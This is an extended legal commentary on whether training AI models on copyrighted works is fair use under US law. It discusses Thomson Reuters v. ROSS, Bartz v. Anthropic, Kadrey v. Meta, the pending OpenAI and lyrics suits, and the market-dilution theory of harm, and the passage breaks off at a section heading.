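In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the New York appeals court ruled for Fox. It accepted that helping customers find clips quickly was somewhat transformative. But many news items last only a few minutes, so a ten-minute clip usually gave the customer everything Fox had broadcast on a subject. Customers were also willing to pay for searchable clips, so TVEyes was keeping money that Fox might have earned by licensing them. Judge Dennis Jacobs, who had objected to counting lost licence fees in *Texaco*, wrote the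 opinion. He had a better reason to count them here, because TVEyes was selling the programmes themselves.

In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), four publishers sued a non-profit library over 127 printed books that it had scanned in full and lent online. The Archive normally lent each book to no more people at a time than there were printed copies in its own and partner libraries' stock. The same appeals court held that the lending was not commercial but was still unfair, because borrowers used the scans as they would the publishers' own books, to read them. Google had also copied every page and won, so scanning alone doesn't explain why the Archive lost.

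### Training a search engine on Westlaw's headnotes

ROSS Intelligence also lost, although it never showed its customers the material it had copied. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled in its dispute with Thomson Reuters. This was the first US appellate ruling on AI training.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers pay to search for court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write the headnotes above them, which summarise passages and link to them. A company called ROSS wanted to let lawyers type a question in ordinary English and get back the passages that answered it.

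ROSS hired a company called LegalEase to write memos that would teach its program which passages answer a question. LegalEase and a subcontractor produced about 25,000 of them. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes.

Suppose a judge wrote: "Having taken the March rent with full knowledge of the dog, the landlord may not now demand possession on its account." Westlaw's headnote might read: "A landlord who accepts rent after learning of a tenant's breach waives the right to evict for that breach." The memo's question would then be: "Does a landlord who accepts rent after learning of a tenant's breach waive the right to evict for that breach?" The judge's sentence about the dog would be the great answer, and a passage about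 dog bites might be an irrelevant one. The great answers were most often the passages Westlaw had linked to the headnotes, so the memos used the editors' links as well as their wording.

ROSS converted the memos into data, from which its program learned patterns that separated good answers from bad ones. The product searched about ten million judicial opinions and returned passages from them. It was not generative AI, because it wrote nothing of its own. ROSS competed directly with Westlaw, advertising against it at similar prices. Its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched to ROSS. The company closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit Thomson Reuters had brought in 2020.

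ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, checked them one by one and granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment, a ruling without trial, on 2,243. In 2023 he had left the main issues to a jury. He changed his mind in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025), admitting that wisdom had come to him late. On appeal, ROSS no longer disputed that its contractors had copied the headnotes or that it was responsible for what they did.

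### Can anyone own a one-sentence summary of the law?

ROSS argued that copyright did not cover the headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for a unanimous panel that they had the "creative spark" *Feist* requires. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, Brinsa's (2026) commentary on the ruling, explains that an editor has to decide which points in an opinion matter and how to state them. Rural's alphabetical list of telephone numbers involved no such choices.

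Bibas had gone further, comparing the editor to a sculptor who cuts away marble. He thought that even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion could be original, because the editor had chosen that sentence. The appeals court left this question open, since none of the 2,243 headnotes copied an opinion verbatim. That was wise, because if choosing one sentence were enough, a publisher could claim rights in a judge's own words by printing them above the opinion.

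ROSS also argued for the same result under merger, the doctrine that had left the sweepstake rule in *Morrissey* unprotected. Bibas had rejected this argument because a point of law can be stated in many ways, and the appeals court also upheld the copyright. Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got merger wrong.

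This objection has some force because Westlaw tells its editors to put accuracy first, include only essential facts, keep a headnote under 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language. An editor who follows these instructions has much less freedom than a novelist. Deciding that an opinion contains an important point about rent also seems closer to having an idea than to expressing one. Copyright can protect a creative selection of many such points, but protecting the selection is different from protecting a sentence about one of them.

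On the other hand, ROSS's expert had picked out headnotes whose wording differed significantly from the opinions, so the judge's wording was at least one other way to state each point. The headnote about the landlord could also have begun with the tenant, or referred to forfeiting a right rather than waiving it. The court was therefore probably right that most of these headnotes had not merged with the law they described. They should still get only thin protection, but ROSS might have lost even then, because its contractors often did little more than add a question mark to them.

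### The four factors

Even though copyright protected the headnotes, ROSS could still have won on fair use. Bibas and the appeals court agreed on every fair use factor except the amount taken.

| Factor | Trial ruling, 2025 | Appeal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Favoured Thomson Reuters | Favoured Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the copied work | Favoured ROSS | Slightly favoured ROSS |
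| Amount and importance of the part taken | Favoured ROSS | Favoured Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Favoured Thomson Reuters | Favoured Thomson Reuters |

ROSS argued that its purpose was different because lawyers read headnotes, while its program only used them to learn. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but reasoned that ROSS was building a tool to help people find relevant law, which is also what Westlaw uses headnotes for. Thomson Reuters had itself trained a Westlaw search tool on them. The court called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best".

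A footnote describes how ROSS tried to access Westlaw with a law firm's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and how one employee posed as a solo lawyer. The court said that if good faith still matters to fair use, these facts counted against ROSS. They seem to have made little difference to the result, which was based on competition.

The second factor gave ROSS a little help because the headnotes were published and mostly factual.

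On the amount taken, ROSS pointed out that it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. In an earlier filing, ROSS Intelligence (2025) gave the figure as 0.076 per cent of more than 28 million, which is at least 21,000 headnotes. This probably describes the larger set used for the training memos as a whole, since the 2,243 headnotes in the ruling are only about 0.008 per cent of the total.

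The percentage didn't matter to the appeals court, which treated each headnote as a complete work and asked whether ROSS had taken more than it needed. The court found that it had, because ROSS could have written its questions from the opinions. Bibas had decided this factor the other way. He followed Leval's approach in *Google Books* and measured what the public could see, and ROSS's customers saw no headnotes. Under Bibas's approach, a developer that keeps its training data hidden does well on the third factor, but under the appeals court's approach it also has to explain why it needed that data.

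The last factor favored Thomson Reuters because ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw. The judges had already shown interest in this at the June hearing, which Ritti and Whitford (2026) describe in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*.

The court's view of the market faces a serious objection. Law firms that switched to ROSS were getting a different way to search public documents, not Westlaw's headnotes more cheaply, and copyright doesn't protect anyone from that kind of competition. Connectix, too, sold a rival product that contained none of the owner's code, and it won. So the market factor can't decide the case alone, because whether the lost customers count as harm depends on whether ROSS had a good enough reason to copy.

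### Why the older cases did not save ROSS

ROSS relied on *Google Books* and the software cases. The court easily distinguished *Google Books*. Searching for a phrase is different from reading a book, and a search may lead someone to buy the book, whereas ROSS did not intend to send lawyers to Westlaw. The comparison would have been closer if Google had copied a rival's index of books to build its own.

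In the software cases, Accolade and Connectix had to copy code to reach the unprotected methods inside it. ROSS, by contrast, already had ten million opinions that it could use freely, and its contractors used headnotes because the headnotes offered "an easy way" to frame questions. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

Bibas had drawn a similar line in 2025, but Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, argued that *Oracle* doesn't fit it. Google did not strictly need Java's commands, since other smartphones ran well without accommodating Java programmers. Sag is right that convenience mattered in *Oracle*, but it was the convenience of millions of programmers who had already learned the commands and would have had to learn new ones. Only ROSS and its contractors saved effort by using Westlaw's wording.

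Copying also saved ROSS only a modest amount. If a lawyer paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes to write a fresh question from an opinion, 25,000 questions cost $250,000. Thomson Reuters had refused to license the headnotes to a competitor, so ROSS could not have paid for them. Under Gordon's theory, a refusal can justify copying when the owner is trying to suppress criticism. The justification is weaker when the copier can produce its own material for a reasonable price. It would be stronger if no competitor could recreate the training data.

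Sag also criticised the trial court for not engaging with the decisions on plagiarism detection and library digitisation. The appeal court addressed *Google Books*, but in doing so it narrowed the principle of non-expressive use. ROSS's copying was about as non-expressive as copying can be, because no headnote ever reached a customer. Under Sag's principle, that would normally be enough for fair use. In the Third Circuit, a company must also show that its finished product serves a different purpose from the copied work, or that it had to copy the work to reach unprotected material.

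In April 2026 the court had refused to order another company, UpCodes, to stop publishing building standards online, including standards that governments have made part of the law. The organisation that wrote some of them had asked for the order. Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* records that the court refused because UpCodes would probably succeed in showing fair use, even though it had copied entire standards for partly commercial reasons. The judges in the ROSS appeal then issued an order asking both sides to explain what effect that decision had (Third Circuit, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, 2026). The two results are compatible, because a builder who has to obey a standard needs its exact words, while a lawyer can read the law in the opinion itself, without the headnote.

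### How far the ruling reaches

Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS's system was not generative, and it competed with the product it had learned from. A different court could accept all her reasoning and still find that training a chatbot on novels is fair use, because answering questions about chemistry or writing computer code serves a different purpose from a novel. The decision also binds only the federal courts in the Third Circuit, while most of the large AI lawsuits are in California and New York.

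Copyright owners read the ruling more broadly. Madigan (2026) does so in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a trade group for owners such as publishers, studios and photographers. The ruling does support him on method. If judges look past the training to the purpose of the product, a developer can't win merely by saying that its model learned from the works. That would hurt a company that trained a model on news articles to sell news summaries, but it would matter less to one whose model has hundreds of uses, mostly unrelated to any particular work in the training data.

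Authors Alliance, by contrast, thinks the decision is bad for fair use. The risk is greatest for small developers of search and research tools, who are the most likely to compete with the owner of the best data. A start-up that wants to challenge an established database may now have to pay for new training material, even if its customers would never see the database's own material. Thomson Reuters would answer that it had to pay its editors too. That answer is fair for headnotes, which ROSS could have replaced, but less convincing for data that nobody else can collect.

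ROSS asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December 2026. ROSS plans to petition the Supreme Court, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*. It has ninety days, until 2 March 2027, unless a justice grants more time. The justices accept only a small fraction of such petitions. If they decline this one, the case will return to the trial court in Delaware, which still has to deal with the remaining claims and any damages.

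## Is training a generative model fair use?

ROSS's search tool only found passages that judges had already written. The first two US rulings on models that write their own text came from the federal trial court in San Francisco in June 2025, two days apart. The developer won on training in both cases. But the second judge predicted that most training without permission would be illegal, and thought the first judge had brushed aside the most important fair use factor.

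### Anthropic's library

In early 2021 Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. Anthropic then took at least five million copies from Library Genesis and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, both shadow libraries that give away books whether or not they are under copyright. The company later grew concerned about the legal risk, and in 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. He bought millions of printed books instead, many second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic kept all these books in a digital library and trained its Claude models on selections from it.

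Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California separately considered whether fair use covered the company's training of models on books, its scanning of print books and its library of pirated copies.

Alsup held that the training was fair use and "quintessentially transformative", because Anthropic had used the books to build a model that writes new text. The authors did not claim that Claude had ever shown anyone an infringing passage, and Anthropic ran software to filter such passages out. Alsup assumed in the authors' favour that the models had memorised their books almost word for word, and still ruled for Anthropic. The nature of the works counted against Anthropic, which had valued such books for their good writing. On the amount taken, he followed Leval's approach in *Google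 Books*, asking how much of the books reached the public, and found that none did on the evidence before him.

Alsup found the scanning fair for a narrower reason. Anthropic owned each printed book and replaced it with the scan, which saved space and made the text searchable without adding copies. The Internet Archive had also matched its scans to printed books, but it lent the scans to readers, while Anthropic kept its scans inside the company. The authors would have liked to charge more for digital copies, but Alsup replied that copyright gives them no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

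Judge Alsup refused to excuse the pirated library as fair use. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, and hundreds of engineers could make further copies. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the resulting damages. He left open whether Anthropic had infringed by copying library books for purposes other than training, and said authors could bring a different case if Claude gave users infringing text.

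### Meta's downloads

Meta first tried to license books for its Llama models, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. The publishers mostly did not hold the AI training rights, which belonged to individual authors, and only one proposed a price. Meanwhile, Meta had downloaded Library Genesis to test whether books improved its models. In spring 2023, after escalating the question to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. It stopped pursuing licences after confirming that the collection already contained most of what certain publishers had to offer.

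In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training in an *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He found "no serious question" that Meta's purpose was transformative. People read the authors' books for entertainment or education, but use Meta's Llama to edit emails, translate documents or write computer code. Several of the authors had used such models for recipes, research or medical advice.

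Chhabria found that the nature of the works favoured the authors, because their novels, plays and memoirs were highly expressive, but he gave this factor little weight. He accepted that Meta needed whole books, since a model learns more from a complete book than from half of one. Even when experts tried to make Llama repeat the authors' books, it never produced more than fifty words and punctuation marks from any of them.

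| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: scanning purchased books | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey*: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured the authors | Favoured Meta |
| Nature of the works | Favoured the authors | Slightly favoured the authors | Favoured the authors | Favoured the authors |
| Amount taken | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured the authors | Favoured Meta |
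| Market effect | Favoured Anthropic | Neutral | Favoured the authors | Favoured Meta, for lack of evidence |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair | Fair |

The issue in the last cell of the market row decided *Kadrey*. Judge Chhabria thought the authors could have won by showing that machine-written books would crowd out theirs, but they hardly argued the point and offered no evidence about their own sales. He wrote that they had "made the wrong arguments". The case was not a class action, so everyone else whose books Meta used can still sue.

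He also left undecided the claim that Meta had infringed the authors' separate right to control distribution by uploading their books. Meta had downloaded the books with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a computer often uploads pieces of a file to strangers while it downloads the rest. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows these lawsuits, describes the two sides arguing that July over how to proceed with this claim.

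### Does it matter where the copies came from?

Alsup doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought. He called such copying "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer immediately trained on the book and then deleted it. He did not have to apply that rule, because Anthropic had built a permanent library.

Chhabria thought that calling the downloads piracy assumed the answer, since a fair use ruling decides whether the copying was unlawful. Because Meta downloaded the works for training, he found that the downloads shared the training's transformative purpose. He thought downloading from shadow libraries could still matter if it showed bad faith, although the Supreme Court has doubted that bad faith is relevant to fair use. It could also matter if it supported the libraries, for instance through advertising revenue, but the authors had no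 evidence of this.

The judges disagreed partly because the facts differed. Anthropic stored books it never meant to train on, while the evidence suggested that all of Meta's downloads were for training. The judges would probably still disagree about a company that downloads a book, trains on it and deletes it.

The harm to the author looks small in that case. The company avoids paying for one copy, and if it had bought the book second-hand or borrowed it from a library, as Google did, the author would have earned nothing anyway. But judges deciding fair use must also consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Anthropic's lawyer conceded at the hearing that academic publishing would collapse if anyone with a research purpose could take any textbook. A critic may quote a novel without permission, but has never been entitled to a free copy of it. Alsup's position is therefore more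 persuasive for books on sale than for books that nobody sells or lends.

The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress but doesn't bind judges, took a position between the two. Its pre-publication report *Generative AI Training*, released in May 2025, concluded that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer but not decide the case on its own.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

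After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial, over piracy alone, against a class of authors and publishers. US law ordinarily allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The class covered more than 482,000 books, so Anthropic risked paying at least $360 million and conceivably more than $72 billion. In August 2025, it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

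Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The payment comes to about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected some class members' objections that the sum was too small or the lawyers' fees too high. The court-approved schedule in PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) set a deadline of 15 November for the first payments.

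The class was much smaller than the seven million downloads because Anthropic had several copies of many books and the class included only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time. Authors of unregistered books got nothing, even if Anthropic had downloaded and used their work.

Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* notes that the settlement covers only past liability for pirated works. The $3,000 is therefore not the price of a training licence, and under Alsup's ruling Anthropic could have trained on the same books after buying second-hand copies for a few dollars each. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review his ruling on training.

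### Do models learn as people do?

The writers who sued in *Bartz* argued that training a model is like teaching a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup used the comparison against them, reasoning that people have always read books, remembered them and drawn on them in their own writing, and that making them pay each time would be "unthinkable". He added that even someone who memorised the modern classics and wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe.

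Readers may do this, but they don't need fair use for it, because reading and remembering are not copying in the legal sense. Robert Brauneis, a law professor, discusses this difference at length in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2025), and rejects the idea that human learning justifies copying by machines. When people do make copies in order to learn, they often have to pay. Texaco lost a fair use case over articles its scientists had photocopied for their own research. The Copyright Office similarly said that a student can't rely on fair use to copy every book in a library for their education.

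Comparing training to human reading can even help authors. A book's ordinary purpose is for people to read and learn from it, so if a model learns from it as a reader does, the developer has copied it for that same purpose, which is hard to call transformative. A group of law professors made this argument in support of the authors in *Kadrey*. Alsup did not fully address it. He compared the models behind Claude to a reader who wants to become a writer, but he also held that training had almost nothing to do with the ordinary use of a book.

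Chhabria avoided the problem by rejecting the comparison. He reasoned that nobody reads a novel by guessing missing words billions or trillions of times, as a model does in training. He also noted that a teacher who copies a book for a student helps one person, while Meta built a tool that anyone can use.

Training also differs from human learning in scale. Llama 3 was trained on fifteen trillion tokens, or roughly eleven trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read that much. This doesn't show that the training was unfair, because a tool that is useful to millions of people also benefits the public more than one educated student does. But a rule that did no harm when each reader could write only a few books in a lifetime may cause harm when a model can write thousands in a day.

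The comparison with human learning does help developers defend what a model has learned. Copyright doesn't protect facts, methods or styles, however someone learned them, so an author can't object merely because a model has learned how to pace a thriller. Developers still need another argument for the copies they made to train the model.

### Does training use an author's expression?

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued in *Fair Learning* (2021) that copying should generally be allowed when its purpose is to use material that copyright doesn't protect. For example, a company that trains a self-driving car on photographs of stop signs wants the car to recognise stop signs, and has no interest in the lighting or composition that the photographer's copyright protects. They conceded that a system trained to write songs is a harder case, because its developer may want the creative parts of the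 songs.

Defenders of language models say that these models, too, extract patterns. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, told the court in the OpenAI litigation that developers copy works to analyse them, not to let people read them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as the first of four arguments in the briefs that OpenAI published. One novel also contributes very little to a large model. A 100,000-word novel makes up about one part in 110 million of a fifteen-trillion-token training set.

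Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, disputes this account in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025). She argues that developers exploit works for their expression, and that the older technology cases therefore give them little support.

The way training works supports her on this. Suppose a model is trained on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*: "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times". After the second "it was the", thousands of words would be grammatical, but Dickens chose "worst". Training pushes the model towards his choice, and does the same for every other word in the book. In a sentence, copyright protects the choice and order of words.

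Chhabria relied on this reasoning when Meta compared itself to Google Books and to the companies that had copied game software to find out how it worked. Google's search would work just as well if the scanned books were full of gibberish, but Llama would not, because a model has to learn from good writing to write well. Alsup had similar evidence, since Anthropic's customers wanted Claude to write as well as the authors did.

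This disproves the claim that training uses only facts about books, but it doesn't settle whether training passes Matthew Sag's test for non-expressive use. Google's scans also contained every word of the books, but the test depends on what reaches the public. In *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023), Sag applied the test to generative models and concluded that training should usually pass if the model doesn't reproduce protected expression in its output.

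Sag's test explains both 2025 rulings well, since neither model had output any substantial part of the plaintiffs' books to the public. The test makes fair use depend heavily on output, so a developer whose model reproduces whole songs can't use the defence that worked for Anthropic in *Bartz*, even if it trained the model in the same way.

### Which purpose counts?

*Warhol* focused on the particular use in dispute, which gave copyright owners their best argument about the purpose of a use. In a brief against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that AI training has no transformative purpose and that *Warhol* undermines the fair use decisions that developers rely on.

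The purpose of training is hard to define because people can describe it at several levels of generality, as they can the plot of a play. At the most general level, Anthropic copied a thriller to build a tool for working with language, which is nothing like publishing a thriller. More specifically, it copied the thriller partly so that Claude could write good fiction, which is closer to the purpose of publishing one. If it had trained a model only on Andrea Bartz's novels and sold it as a way to get more novels like hers, the two purposes would be nearly the same.

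Chhabria accepted that a purpose can be more or less transformative. He thought training a model designed to produce competing works could be less transformative than training a general one, though probably still somewhat transformative. The Copyright Office described a similar range. It put training a model for research or for moderating online content at the end favourable to fair use, and training an existing image model further to generate characters from a popular animated series at the other end.

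This approach is better than calling all training transformative or none of it. It disadvantages developers, though, because a general model has many uses, some of which compete with the works it learned from. The Third Circuit also looked beyond the training to the finished product when it ruled against ROSS, but its task was easier because that product did only one thing.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, would deal with this by judging each function separately. Rijo reports that in a brief supporting neither side in the OpenAI case, the foundation argued that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably was not. That distinction follows *Warhol*'s focus on particular uses, and a court could apply it without approving or condemning a whole company.

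### Did developers need these works?

Fair use also depends on whether the copier had a good reason to take so much. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained Claude without the authors' books, or without any books, by spending more on staff writers, editing and computing. He still held that the copying was "reasonably necessary". A language model needs billions of words, and if it needs hundreds of thousands of books, using any one is about as reasonable as using another.

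The music publishers in a separate case against Anthropic have found a weakness in this reasoning. Anthropic says it has no particular need for their lyrics, and the publishers reply that this defeats its defence, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). If no single work matters, the developer can't explain why it had to take any particular one. *Warhol* helps the publishers because the foundation lost partly for lack of a good reason to use Goldsmith's photograph in particular.

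Their argument goes too far if a court applies it to one work at a time. Google didn't need any particular book for its search service either, but the service would have been much less useful if it had left out every book whose author objected. The better test is whether the developer could have done without all the works whose owners refuse permission. It may well have been able to do without lyrics. Losing all modern books and journalism would matter much more, although the Common Pile models show that a developer can build something useful from openly licensed text.

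Making substitutes would also cost the developer of a generative model far more than it would have cost ROSS. Suppose a model needs 200,000 books of 100,000 words each, and writers paid $60 an hour produce 500 words an hour. Commissioning new books would cost $2.4 billion, nearly ten thousand times as much as writing 25,000 questions for ROSS.

Licences would be a cheaper alternative if developers could get them. Lemley and Casey thought there were too many owners for this to be realistic, so requiring permission would stop the training and no owner would be paid. Meta's failed negotiations give that argument some support. But Anthropic barely tried to get licences, and Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology, since companies expecting to make billions or trillions of dollars would find a way to pay. He was probably right about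 the largest companies and large publishers. A university or start-up would find licensing much harder if it had to locate hundreds of thousands of individual authors.

### The OpenAI litigation

The most closely watched pending case tests these arguments on news articles as well as books. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a panel of judges sent a dozen similar cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. According to Rijo, publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works.

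The parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. News organisations opposed the companies' motions on 23 October, arguing that granting them would let technology companies copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including publishers, librarians, actors and members of Congress, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government backs OpenAI and Microsoft.

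The number of briefs on each side is weak evidence of who will win, and it isn't always clear which side a brief supports. OpenAI quoted Sag's brief among twenty that it said favoured fair use, while Hendrix lists Sag as supporting neither party.

Stein doesn't have to follow Alsup or Chhabria, but he must follow the federal appeals court in New York. That court's decisions in *Google Books* and *HathiTrust* help the companies, while its decisions in *Texaco*, *TVEyes* and *Hachette* help the publishers. If Stein finds that ChatGPT gave people the articles themselves, as TVEyes did with news programmes, the case will look much less like *Bartz*.

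### The lyrics case

Music publishers including Universal, Concord and ABKCO are suing Anthropic over the lyrics of 499 songs. They say Claude gave users the lyrics, distorted versions of them and machine-written substitutes, and that Anthropic trained it to answer requests for lyrics. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) describes their summary judgment motion, in which they stress that the authors who sued in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had shown no infringing output.

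Anthropic replies that it collected the lyrics along with much other web text, and that training on them was transformative. It also argues that a user who asks for lyrics is the infringer, and that many of the examples came from requests by the publishers' own agents, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

The argument about users could decide the claims over output, because Anthropic says the publishers have dropped their claims that it is liable for other people's infringement. The argument would help Anthropic less with the claims over training, because a model that readily supplies lyrics is some evidence of what its developer trained it to do, whoever is legally responsible for a particular answer. Requests by the publishers' agents are weaker evidence of what ordinary users receive, but they show what the model could produce.

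Judge Eumi Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026 and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute. Her difficulty is understandable because a copied verse, a garbled verse and a new song on the same theme raise different questions, and the new song may contain nothing that the publishers own.

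The publishers also brought a larger suit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed it on 4 November but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. Neither Stein nor Lee appears to have ruled on fair use by early December.

### Pictures, recordings and video

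Owners of pictures and films can often show a judge the output next to the original, an advantage that the authors in *Bartz* lacked. When Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, they included examples of characters it had produced on request, such as Darth Vader and the Minions. That September they and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. A group of artists had already sued Midjourney, Stability AI and others in 2023, and a judge let their main copyright claims go forward the following year. Hendrix notes that Midjourney and the video company Runway have joined a brief supporting OpenAI.

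Several music companies have chosen to make deals with AI companies. The three major record groups sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024 for allegedly training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. The agreements included licences for new services, so the labels can earn money from AI music without a ruling on whether the original training was fair use.

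## Does competition from machine-written works count as harm?

The record companies that settled with Udio and Suno can now earn money from AI music, but most novelists have no such deal. Suppose a novelist without one, Nora Pike, writes detective stories set in a Maine fishing port. Each year her eight books together sell 12,000 copies and earn her $30,000 in royalties. A developer copies all eight without permission and trains a language model on them, along with much other text.

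Pike might lose money in three ways. Users might get whole chapters of her books from the model instead of buying the books. The developer hasn't paid her a fee for the training. And people might use the model to write thousands of new detective stories that copy none of her sentences, and some of her readers might read those instead of her books. Lawyers call this last harm market dilution, and it causes the most disagreement.

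### Copied chapters and unpaid fees

Few people dispute that copied chapters can harm Pike's market, because a reader who gets her book from a chatbot has less reason to buy it. The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, also warns about products that look up documents while answering a question, because the answer may summarise a document so fully that the user never pays for it. A broadcasters' group told the Office that one AI system had reproduced a local station's news stories "nearly word for word".

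The claim for unpaid licence fees is weaker because of the circularity that troubled the judges in *Texaco*. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that a market in training licences could develop, but held that copyright didn't entitle authors to it. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria thought it irrelevant whether such a market existed. The U.S. Copyright Office would count lost fees as harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

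| Harm to Pike | Alsup | Chhabria | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives users her text | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The developer pays no training fee | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts if there is a real or likely market |
| New machine-written stories take her readers | Doesn't count | Counts, if she has evidence | Counts |

### How a flood of books could hurt a novelist

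Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the dilution theory at length, even though he ruled for Meta. He began with *Campbell*, under which the only market harm that matters is substitution. He reasoned that a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other, even if the two books share no sentences.

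One new book rarely has much effect on another. If a human rival spends a year writing a mystery about a fishing port, Pike may lose a few dozen sales. Chhabria thought language models were different because people can use them to produce "literally millions" of works with very little time or creativity. Those works could take sales from Pike directly, or fill online shops until readers no longer notice Pike's work.

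He expected some authors to suffer more than others. Agatha Christie's readers look for her name, so machine-written mysteries would probably do her little harm, but they might prevent the next Christie from being noticed. He thought news articles and gardening guides were more exposed than most novels, because their readers mainly want clear and accurate information.

Chhabria also said that courts should compare the actual market with one in which developers trained their models without copyrighted books, since language models would exist anyway. Suppose Pike loses 2,000 sales a year to machine-written mysteries, and would have lost 1,500 to a model trained only on licensed and public-domain text. The copying then accounts for 500 lost sales a year, or $1,250 in royalties. Chhabria expected the difference to be significant, because evidence in the case suggested that books make models better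 at long and creative writing.

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had not mentioned dilution in their complaint. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books, at least in the short period he studied. The plaintiffs replied with little more than an expert's brief discussion of reports that AI-written books were flooding Amazon. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with works like Sarah Silverman's memoir, how many sales they took from those works and how much of this effect depended on the copying. In the Internet Archive case, the appeals court had inferred harm without sales data, but in that case readers could borrow the publishers' own books for free.

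But he predicted that authors who brought evidence of dilution would often win. Other judges don't have to follow that prediction, because he didn't need it to decide the case.

### Schoolchildren and royalty pools

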